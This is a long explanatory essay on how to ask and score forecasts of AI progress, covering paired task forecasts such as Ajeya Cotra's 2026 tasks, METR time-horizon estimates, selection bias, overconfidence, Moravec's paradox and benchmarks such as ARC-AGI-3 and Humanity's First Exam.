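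Even seemingly trivial changes to a prompt can affect whether a model succeeds. Ball and colleagues moved the list to the start of their counting question, without adding any advice, and GPT-4's accuracy on lists of 20 rose from 48% to 76%. When they kept the original wording but replaced "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra", accuracy fell from 48% to 30%. Before giving a probability, a respondent should therefore spend an hour trying to get an existing model to do the task, using several wordings and the tools that the question allows.

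## Asking for a likely task and an unlikely one

Even a well-tested answer to the least-impressive question sets only an upper limit on the progress an expert expects. Someone who is 95% sure that no robot will empty a dishwasher by the end of 2028 has told us how much progress would surprise them, but not how little would. They may expect robots to master every other kitchen task or to make no progress at all, and the forecast would come true in either case. The reversed question from the GPT-4 threads has the same limitation, because a feat given a 5% chance also marks the upper end of what the respondent expects.

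In a paired question, the respondent names a task AI will probably do by a given date and a harder one it probably will not. The respondent expected too much progress if AI does neither task by then, and too little if it does both.

Suppose the respondent gives the easier task an 80% chance and the harder one 20%, and any AI that can do the harder task can also do the easier one. Then there is a 20% chance that AI will do both, a 20% chance that it will do neither, and a 60% chance that it will do only the easier one. The pair works as a 60% credible interval with tasks instead of dates as its ends.

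### Cotra's ten tasks

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published five such pairs on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She was about 80% sure AI would do the easier task in each pair by the end of the year, and about 80% sure it would not do the harder one. Where she had left the budget unclear, she assumed the AI could spend about what a person would charge for the same work. For tasks that would be expensive to test, she planned to rely on friends who knew current systems well.

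The table shortens her task descriptions and gives the verdicts from her August post on Planned Obsolescence. A dash in the last column means the August verdict is the latest.

| Field | Task | Chance | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done | Done |
| Game play | Win at Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player | 20% | Not done | – |
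| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear | – |
| Logistics | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Clearly not done | – |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | 80% | Not done, but on track | – |
| Video | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not done, but possible by December | – |
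| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that people buy | 80% | Probably done | – |
| Game design | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, as good as ones Cotra admires | 20% | Not done | – |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done | Done |
| Mathematics | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | 20% | Ambiguous, but beaten "in spirit" | Done |

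Cotra delegated much of the checking to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, which disagreed about the party. Fable concluded that AI had probably organised one without anyone documenting it, while Sol concluded that it probably had not. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. Every component seemed to exist, but she had not seen AI do the whole job, perhaps because setting it up would take more trouble and money than a child's party is worth. She was much surer that AI had not organised a wedding, since companies have an obvious reason to sell that service and she would have heard of the first one.

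Several start-ups seemed to offer exactly the kind of video Cotra had described, but the best examples the two models could find were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. She judged the visual novels more generously. Some games on sale were advertised as almost entirely made by AI, though she suspected that people had given the AI more than one paragraph of instructions. She still counted the task as probably done because she thought a good general harness could meet her stricter terms.

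The Pokémon verdict has better support. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one game in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Fable finished another in June in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was close to how long a child would take. Between January and August, she changed the harder game task from matching a top player to matching a top player with 50 hours of practice. This made the task easier, so it did not help her forecast, and AI had still not done it. In one project, agents with a harness built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher.

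The forecast about the mathematics paper was ambiguous in August because of the word "write". AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs or counterexamples verified by proof-checking software. Several people told Cotra that the agents could not explain their work well enough to produce a paper without help. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she was inclined to give AI the credit, but she noted that the forecast might hold through the end of the year if "write" was read strictly.

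Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189* (2026) that in October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, along with many others. The average problem had taken about three hours of computing. Top journals publish solutions to problems of that rank. Cotra's forecast also fails if AI can write up just one of them acceptably. With so many to choose from, it is hard to believe that it could not, so the fair verdict for December is "done".

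Cotra admitted that she had set the two video tasks too close together, because most of the difficulty of a ten-minute film may lie in making four coherent minutes. She could have caught this with a little arithmetic. If the harder task includes the easier one, chances of 20% for the harder and 80% for the easier imply that an AI able to do the easier task has only a one in four chance (0.2 ÷ 0.8) of also doing the harder one. Those forecasts are inconsistent with the view that an AI able to make the short video could probably make the film too.

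The mathematics pair has a different weakness, which is that it partly compares two skills. An olympiad problem has a known solution and a time limit, while research requires finding a question worth answering and explaining the result. An AI could in principle do either without the other. A party and a wedding make a better pair, because they need much the same skills on different scales.

### Scoring a pair

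The Brier score described earlier applies to pairs as well. With chances of 80% and 20%, there are four possible results:

| What AI did by the deadline | Average Brier score | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Only the easier task | 0.04 | The pair held |
| Both tasks | 0.34 | The forecaster expected too little |
| Neither task | 0.34 | The forecaster expected too much |
| Only the harder task | 0.64 | The forecaster ranked the tasks wrongly |

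The score is the same whether AI did both tasks or neither, so a scorer should also record the direction of each miss. Even a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right can expect about two pairs in five to fail and an average score of 0.16.

Cotra's deadline is 31 December, so her score is still provisional. If the visual novel and the mathematics paper count as done and the other harder tasks stay undone, her score depends on whether AI manages the party and the four-minute video. She will score 0.10 if it manages both, with four of her five pairs holding; exactly 0.16 if it manages one; and 0.22 if it manages neither, with two pairs holding. All three scores are better than the 0.25 she would get by giving every task a 50% chance, and none suggests poor calibration.

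In August, Cotra said that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had forecast. At that pace, the progress she expected in a year would take eight or nine months. She thought mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, the two game fields a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on schedule.

The number of finished tasks does not establish this, because AI will often finish a task early if it has an 80% chance of finishing it within the year. If AI is equally likely to finish such a task on any given day until it succeeds, it has an even chance of doing so by the middle of June. On the same assumption, by 13 August, when Cotra checked, AI should have done about three of the five easier tasks, and there was roughly an even chance that it would have done at least one of the harder ones. It had done about three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones.

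Her estimate therefore depends on an assumption about timing. If AI's abilities build up through the year, AI should complete most of the tasks near the end, and the same count in August is a sign of fast progress. That assumption is reasonable, but nobody can check it against Cotra's January forecasts because she did not give a date for each task. Anyone who wants to measure pace should also ask for a probability at the halfway point.

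Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the people behind the AI 2027 scenario, measured pace more directly. They had predicted how many quantities would change over time, so they could compare each predicted change with the actual one. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress on these measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised that to about 75% in July after more data came in. Progress was thus slower than in their scenario and, if Cotra is right, faster than in her forecasts. Both can be true because each compares progress with a different set of expectations.

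### How long a task AI can do

For software, Cotra forecast a number called a "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that Cotra had joined by March, tests AI systems and rates each model by this length. The term is unrelated to the horizon of a forecast.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes an average of the successful times for each task. (For some tasks it has only an estimate.) A model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. The curve has this form:

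p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, h is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A length of five hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, and AI usually finishes them much sooner. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model does not have an even chance on every five-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% length of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

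When Cotra made her forecast, the leading model was Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% length of four hours and 49 minutes. Its 80% length was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points give a shallow curve, with a β of about 0.58. This implies that Opus 4.5 already had about a 28% chance of success on a task that takes a person 24 hours, or three working days.

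Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% length that METR would report by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, so in effect she expected that 28% to rise to 50%. She put a 20% chance on less than 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the 50% length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Cotra reckoned that the trend through 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She added a few hours to that in case the recent, faster growth continued.

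In February METR estimated a task length of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 hours, barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, to 66 hours, far above what Cotra had thought likely for December.

The interval was so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the model could not do. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. METR was also only guessing how long many of these tasks would take a person. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it cannot, to put lower and upper bounds on the model's ability. A paired question needs its harder task for the same reason.

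In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra wrote that by 5 March she was guessing the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She also doubted that the measure would mean much at that length, because a team can divide a month-long project into parts in a way that it can't usefully divide the debugging of one failing test. If AI agents can do 80-hour tasks and keep good records, some of them might manage others through projects of almost any size. Cotra thought this would not fully work, because people on a long project rely on a shared sense of its purpose that no list of tasks captures.

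Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026) describes a November experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working operating system. One programmer would need a very long time to do that, but it is hard to say whether this was one long task or thousands of short ones.

In May, METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, it published new results from a suite with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human times in the new suite were METR's estimates.

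A working week, about 40 hours, is well above Cotra's January median and close to the top of the range she thought likely, but far below her March guess. A newer model could still raise the figure before the end of the year. For now, her January range looks more accurate than she believed in March, when she was reacting to a single very noisy measurement.

The measure also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR's tasks are mainly self-contained, with clear instructions and usually automatic marking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On that work, the 50% length in October was a few hours at most.

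Ramez Naam made a similar comparison at 80% reliability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimated the task length for internal work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for vague instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the difference arises because METR uses the times of people who are new to each task, and Naam notes that a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave a gap of three or four times. A forecast about task length therefore has to specify the set of tasks as well as the success rate.

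### Errors in both directions

Cotra had also made forecasts in December 2024, as one of 421 people who answered a survey about AI in 2025. She came third, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, but some of her individual forecasts had large errors.

She overestimated AI's scores on four of the survey's five benchmarks. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. About a week after she answered, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score on it from about 2% to about 24%. Her revenue forecast was too low, and by a much larger margin. She expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion by December 2025, and it reached about $30.5 billion.

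Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of about $4.5 billion when the true figure at the end of 2024 was probably nearer $6.4 billion. Cotra thought she had multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate. The same growth from the higher figure would have given about $24 billion, which is still too low but cuts the error by about half.

Her benchmark forecasts for 2025, taken alone, make her look too optimistic about AI, but lowering her 2026 forecasts in response would have made them worse. In January she thought AI would score about 80 to 85% on the main tiers of FrontierMath by the end of the year. Fable 5 scored 87% in June, as The Decoder reported in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

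She forecast that the same three companies would have revenue of $110 billion a year in December 2026, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion. Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #190* (2026). So this forecast too looks more likely to be too low than too high.

### Why ten tasks are not ten tests

Ten forecasts from one person provide far fewer than ten separate checks on that person's judgement if the same events decide many of them. In the 2025 survey, for example, the announcement of one model, o3, raised the best FrontierMath score by 22 percentage points and the best score on a test of software repairs from 55% to about 72%. Epoch AI also notes that scores on the survey's benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability.

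Cotra's 2026 tasks share causes in the same way. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Such an acceleration would help AI with mathematics, games and party planning at once. Weak reliability and judgement, which Cotra thought would hold AI back in planning a wedding, would also hurt it in planning a party.

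Whether the pairs are independent can make a large difference to the scoring. Suppose Cotra's probabilities were exactly right and each pair had a 20% chance of AI doing both tasks in 2026. If the five pairs were independent, the chance of AI doing all ten tasks would be about 1 in 3,000. If one common cause decided all five pairs, it would be 1 in 5. In that case, a scorer who assumed independence would take AI doing all ten as proof that she had badly underestimated it, even though the result had a 1 in 5 chance of happening.

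The truth is between these extremes, and a standard formula gives a rough estimate. If every pair of n results has a correlation of r, their average is about as informative as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. With a correlation of only 0.1, ten tasks are about as informative as five independent ones.

Asking more people helps less than one might hope, because they have read the same news. The median forecast for 2025 revenue among all 421 participants was $16 billion, slightly worse than Cotra's. Repeating the question in several years helps more, as does choosing fields in which different things could go wrong. For example, a robot's grip, a court's willingness to accept AI's work and a proof in number theory have less in common than five tasks for a language model.

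### Wording the pair

The rules about methods, cost and proof in the earlier model wording can stay as they are. The request itself could run:

> Choose a kind of work. Name the hardest task of that kind that you are at least 80% sure some AI system will do by 31 December 2028 (the likely task), and the easiest one that you are at least 80% sure none will do by then (the unlikely task). Any system that can do the unlikely task should also be able to do the likely one. If AI does the likely task by then, what is the chance that it also does the unlikely one? If your answer is more than 25%, move the tasks further apart.

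The words "hardest" and "easiest" are meant to keep the two tasks as close in difficulty as the respondent's uncertainty allows. Without them, someone could answer that AI will write a polite email and will not govern a country, which would almost certainly be correct but teach nobody anything.

The wording uses 80% instead of the 95% recommended for a single answer because the asker would learn very little from a handful of pairs at 95%. Each pair would have a 90% chance of holding, so five independent pairs would all hold 59% of the time if the forecaster's probabilities were exactly right. At 80%, some pairs should fail, and the asker can see in which direction.

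## Correcting for known biases

AI may do a task sooner than the expert who named it expected, or keep failing at it for years, for reasons that have little to do with how fast AI is improving. Some of these reasons come from how people choose and judge tasks, and others from the order in which AI acquires abilities. Someone who knows these reasons can change the question, or at least interpret the answers more carefully.

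### How asking for the "least" picks out mistakes

The selection effect arises because the task a respondent picks as least impressive tends to be one they misjudged.

Suppose an expert considers twenty tasks that AI cannot yet do. Ten are unimpressive, and AI has a 30% chance of doing each one within two years. The other ten are impressive, and the chance for each is 2%. The expert doesn't know these figures and has to judge which tasks are "safe", meaning at least 95% likely to stay undone over those two years. The expert labels an impressive task safe 90% of the time and an unimpressive one safe 10% of the time.

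On average, the safe list contains nine impressive tasks and one unimpressive one. AI has a 2% chance of doing each impressive task and a 30% chance of doing the unimpressive one, so on average it will do 9 × 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.48 of the ten, or about 5%. An expert who is 95% sure of each answer on the list is therefore well calibrated.

Now suppose the asker wants only the least impressive task on the list. There is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that the expert has wrongly labelled at least one unimpressive task as safe, in which case the answer will be an unimpressive task. The chance that AI does the named task is about 20% (0.65 × 30% + 0.35 × 2%). The expert is four times as likely to be wrong about the answer as about a typical task on the list.

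Considering more tasks makes this worse. With thirty unimpressive candidates instead of ten, the chance that AI does the named task rises to about 29%. The sample wording given earlier has the same drawback, because respondents who follow it keep making the task easier, and each easier version is another chance to make a mistake. The instruction is still worth keeping because many people would otherwise give an answer too safe to be informative.

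This problem is closely related to what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, the chosen option tends to disappoint. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is likely to be an overestimate. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an example from the paper in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of which is error.

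The least-impressive question differs slightly, because the respondent first discards tasks that seem unsafe to name and then chooses by impressiveness, but the choice still favours errors in one direction. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. An expert choosing among tasks of very different difficulty is likewise less exposed to this bias than one choosing among tasks that are nearly alike.

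As a remedy, Smith and Winkler proposed "disciplined skepticism", which means moving each estimate towards what is normal for options of its kind. In the simplest version:

Adjusted value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × average, where w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here s is how much the true values vary, and e is the typical error in an estimate. If the two are equal, w is one half, and the estimate moves halfway to the average. In the example with three worthless options, the true values don't vary, so w is zero and the person should ignore the estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the average and the spread from the whole batch of options.

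For AI tasks, the "average" would be the share of comparable tasks that AI learned to do in earlier two-year periods. Nobody has a good record of that, so an asker needs a cruder correction. The asker could have a second expert check the answer, and move on to the next least impressive task if that expert doesn't agree that AI won't do it within the period. If both experts in the invented example were equally skilled and made their mistakes independently, they would both mislabel a given unimpressive task only 1% of the time, and the chance that AI does the task they settle on would fall from 20% to about 5%. Real experts share many blind spots, so the improvement would be smaller.

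### Overconfidence

People are also too confident that AI will fail at the tasks they did not single out. They tend to imagine one way AI might attempt a task, see why it would fail, and overlook other approaches. In *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*, one participant gave a 95% probability to each of several sweeping claims, including that every suggestion GPT-4 made for using data or computing power more efficiently would strike an AI researcher as hopeless. When a reader pointed out that a single good suggestion would refute this claim, the participant explained that it covered ten attempts and that "every" should have meant 99.5%.

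Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine learning, found a way to detect overconfidence before anyone knows the outcomes. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), he invited readers to answer about 30 questions on subjects from laundry robots to the value of AI companies. Half were yes-or-no questions, which readers answered with a probability. For the other half, readers gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

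Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, reported answers to a question about what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Anyone unsure could have answered 0–100%, but the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever happened. For example, if one person answers 20–50% and another 60–90%, at least one of them must be wrong. People who are all well calibrated at 90% cannot keep giving ranges like these, because in the long run nine in ten of their ranges should contain the answer.

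Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who thought language models would never be useful. The respondents were volunteers who read his website, and some may have had different contests in mind or misunderstood what a 90% range is. This could explain part of the scatter, though probably not all of it on every question.

Results are available for an older and more formal exercise. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, who were either experts in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of these concerned AI's scores on tests, and both groups underestimated progress on all four:

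| Test | Chance superforecasters gave the actual result | Chance experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the superforecasters had been asked in 2022 for something they were 95% sure AI would not do within three years, they could, as a group, have named winning an olympiad gold. The experts also thought this unlikely, but they were less than 95% sure.

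The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. So they were not doubtful about new technology in general. But the four AI results are a small sample, and they are not independent, because better language models helped with all of them.

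A later survey gives a more balanced picture. Epoch AI's analysis of the 421 forecasts for 2025, the survey in which Cotra came third, includes these medians:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (1 matches a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
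| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were unusually bullish. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts were about right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. They missed on Cybench partly because many wrongly expected developers to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. Lifland and Kokotajlo made a larger error on software repairs, predicting a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best was 74.5%.

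The kind of error that appears can depend on who makes the predictions and what they are asked. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded public predictions about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI. One person had predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, but the best result was 37.2%. Taylor warns that people who expect AI to impress are more likely to volunteer striking short-range predictions. The least-impressive question asks everyone, including enthusiasts, for something AI won't do. An answer can be wrong only if AI does the task, so every wrong answer is an underestimate.

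That makes overconfidence hard to distinguish from the selection effect. In the invented example, if experts give 20 independent answers at 95% confidence, an asker should expect AI to do four of the tasks even if the experts' confidence was right for the safe list as a whole. An asker who ignored selection would think the experts were overconfident, since well-calibrated claims would do that badly less than 2% of the time. To tell the two apart, an asker can have each expert list five or more tasks of varying difficulty that they are 95% sure AI will not do, and score them all. If AI does about 5% of all the listed tasks but 20% of the least impressive ones, the selection effect explains the difference. If AI does 20% of all the listed tasks, the experts were overconfident.

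The tournament results also suggest ways to correct for overconfidence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that simply continued the current trend, although the rule did better partly because some questions were about slow-moving quantities. Before naming a task, an expert should therefore check where the trend would put AI by the deadline and explain any departure from it.

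### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was far easier to make computers play board games and pass intelligence tests at an adult level than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He attributed this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Evolution has refined seeing, grasping and walking over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without noticing any effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard only because human brains are poorly adapted to it.

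The two answers from Yudkowsky's panel fit this pattern, since AI passed the language test in 2019 but still hadn't done the strict version of the dishwasher task years later. Vision tests show the same contrast, even though they involve no robots. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes BabyVision, a set of 388 puzzles such as following a line through a tangle or counting stacked blocks. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, against 94.1% for adults. Most of the leading models did worse than the average three-year-old, although such models score above 90% on tests of expert knowledge.

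Moravec's paradox is only a rough rule, and it doesn't predict the order in which AI will learn tasks that need no eyes or hands. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist took up that problem in *gpt-4 prediction*. That essay considered answering the GPT-4 thread with Morse code, which no earlier GPT model could read, but rejected the idea.

The essay starts from research on how language models improve as they grow. Larger models are almost never worse, but some abilities improve smoothly while others stay at zero and then appear abruptly. Whether a model seems to have an ability also depends on the choice of test and on irrelevant details of wording. Even with a fixed test, abilities appear in an order that has little to do with how hard the tasks seem to people. Nostalgebraist expected some GPT model to read Morse eventually, but saw no reason to think this would take a model larger than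 GPT-4. Nobody could therefore learn anything about GPT-4 or the forecaster from whether it succeeded, and if enough people guessed, somebody would gain an undeserved reputation for insight.

GPT-4 could read Morse code. The post that nostalgebraist had linked to, *GPT-3 Catching Fish in Morse Code*, reported that GPT-3 could recite the code for every letter but tended to produce mangled versions of one phrase when asked to write a message. *Large Language Models for Ciphers* (Noever, 2023), published within about two months of GPT-4's release, reported that GPT-4 decoded all three test messages without any worked examples. Two of the three were famous lines from films, including "I know kung fu", so the model might have guessed part of the answer.

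A larger test removes most of that doubt. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, gave several models 501 texts in Morse and counted only perfect decodings:

| Model (2024 versions) | Texts decoded perfectly |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% |

Three companies' leading models, released within months of one another, scored from 0% to 96% on the same simple Morse task. The researchers gave every model the same general instructions, which may have suited some better than others. But a gap that wide still supports nostalgebraist's view, because nobody could have predicted it from how hard Morse is for people.

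The results also show how much depends on the resolution rule. In *Improving Morse Code Support in ChatGPT*, a request on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the chatbot got letters wrong and sometimes left out words. A forecast that GPT-4 would not read Morse "reliably" might have led to a long argument.

Nostalgebraist was right to leave Morse off the list. A respondent who knows only that earlier models couldn't do a task, and has no reason to think it needs a model larger than the next one, cannot be 95% sure that the next one will fail at it.

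The wider claim that specific forecasts of this kind are little better than gambling goes too far, because a benchmark averages over hundreds of questions, which partly evens out the erratic arrival of single abilities. That is probably one reason the median forecast for FrontierMath came within a percentage point of the result. The essay also forecast that GPT-4 would not be very useful and that businesses would go on using it much as they had used GPT-3. It proposed checking this against OpenAI's revenue, which the company expected to grow dramatically. nostalgebraist thought that either the company's expectation or the essay's forecast would come true, but not both. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $5.5 billion a year, according to Epoch AI, so the forecast failed. It was still worth making, unlike an answer about Morse, because its failure was evidence about how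 quickly people learn to use a new technology.

Experts who judge a task by how hard it is for people can err in either direction. An olympiad gold medal seemed a safer answer than it was, while household chores seem closer to being automated than they are. In her August check on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra similarly found that AI was settling open questions in mathematics but was not clearly able to organise a child's party.

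To correct for this, an asker can keep measuring impressiveness by human training time, which audiences understand, but also ask what the task requires that current systems lack. An answer like "It needs to feel how firmly it is holding a wet glass" gives a reason to expect failure, unlike "Even a child can do it." It also helps to ask for one task each in language, vision and physical work, because a person's sense of difficulty may be wrong in different ways in each.

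### Tasks with clear rules are easier for AI

A forecast that outsiders can check needs a task with a clear goal, a definite ending and an agreed way to score the result. AI learns such tasks fastest, because a developer can have a model attempt them thousands of times, score every attempt automatically and train the model on its successes. Forecasts with good resolution rules therefore tend to be about tasks that AI will do sooner than the loosely defined work those tasks stand for.

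Someone looking for an unimpressive task that AI could not do might well have chosen ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in late March 2026. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve the games without preparation, but The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that every leading model at first scored below 1%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% at a cost of about $10,000, and once mistook a game about combinations of keys for the arcade game *Breakout*.

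OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with the standard one that the organisers provide for every model. The organisers called it the best model they had tested, but said that a nearly perfect score did not prove AGI, because the games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect.

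Both of the organisers' judgements are reasonable. Learning unfamiliar games from scratch is a real ability that AI lacked in the spring, and the neutral score of 62.7% is enough to show that. But unlike these games, an office or a kitchen does not reset after a mistake, and often nobody can say exactly what would count as success.

In science, AI can do far better on exam-style questions than on tasks closer to research. According to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, AI reached 93% in 2025 on a set of graduate-level science questions, on which human experts score 81.2%. On PaperArena, a test closer to research, the best AI system scored 38.8%, while people with doctorates scored 83.5%. On a test based on published astrophysics papers, AI could reproduce fewer than 20% of the results. Yet of more than 500 studies of AI in medicine, nearly half used exam-style questions, and only 5%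 used data from real patients.

Epoch AI similarly argues that a high score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, does not show that AI could take over the research. The test gives a model a well-defined problem with quick feedback, while real research involves many jobs at once and millions of lines of code.

It is better to ask respondents for the ability they have in mind, a checkable task that stands for it, and the chance that an AI able to do the task would also have the ability. Asking for vaguer tasks instead would bring back the disputes that resolution rules exist to prevent. Suppose an expert doubts that AI can run a small charity's finances, names a bookkeeping exam as the test, and gives only a 30% chance that an AI able to pass the exam could do the job. If an AI passes, readers will already know that the expert thought such an AI probably couldn't do the job. An asker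 can also use human judges to test the ability itself. For example, three accountants could each review a month of the AI's work without knowing who did it, and decide by majority whether they would accept it from an employee.

### Simple failures can outlast great progress

The biases so far all concern single answers. Another appears when someone asks the question every year and treats the series of answers as a measure of progress.

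Experts' answers can stay equally unimpressive while AI improves greatly. Suppose there are 1,000 equally unimpressive tasks, and over four years the number AI cannot do falls from 400 to 40 and then to 4. A well-informed expert asked for the least impressive task AI cannot do will still name one of the remaining failures each time. The answers also don't reflect progress on more impressive tasks. AI could go from failing school algebra to proving major theorems without changing them.

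On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 elementary questions. One question is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. *Humanity's First Exam* contrasts such questions with AI's recent achievements in mathematics, which include computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

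Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Those five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every close variant of a question. Nearly three-quarters of all wrong answers were to questions about what a picture showed. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with questions about text and symbols.

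The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if a failure would seem absurd to the public. The test therefore does not show that models fail at 14% of simple tasks in general. The researchers selected questions this way deliberately, to find weak spots, but the least-impressive question selects failures in much the same way.

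The resolution rule determines whether these failures count. Each of the five best models gave at least one correct answer in every group of related questions over repeated attempts. A forecast that AI will be unable to count steaming mugs has therefore already failed if one success is enough to refute it, but it may hold for years if AI must be right every time.

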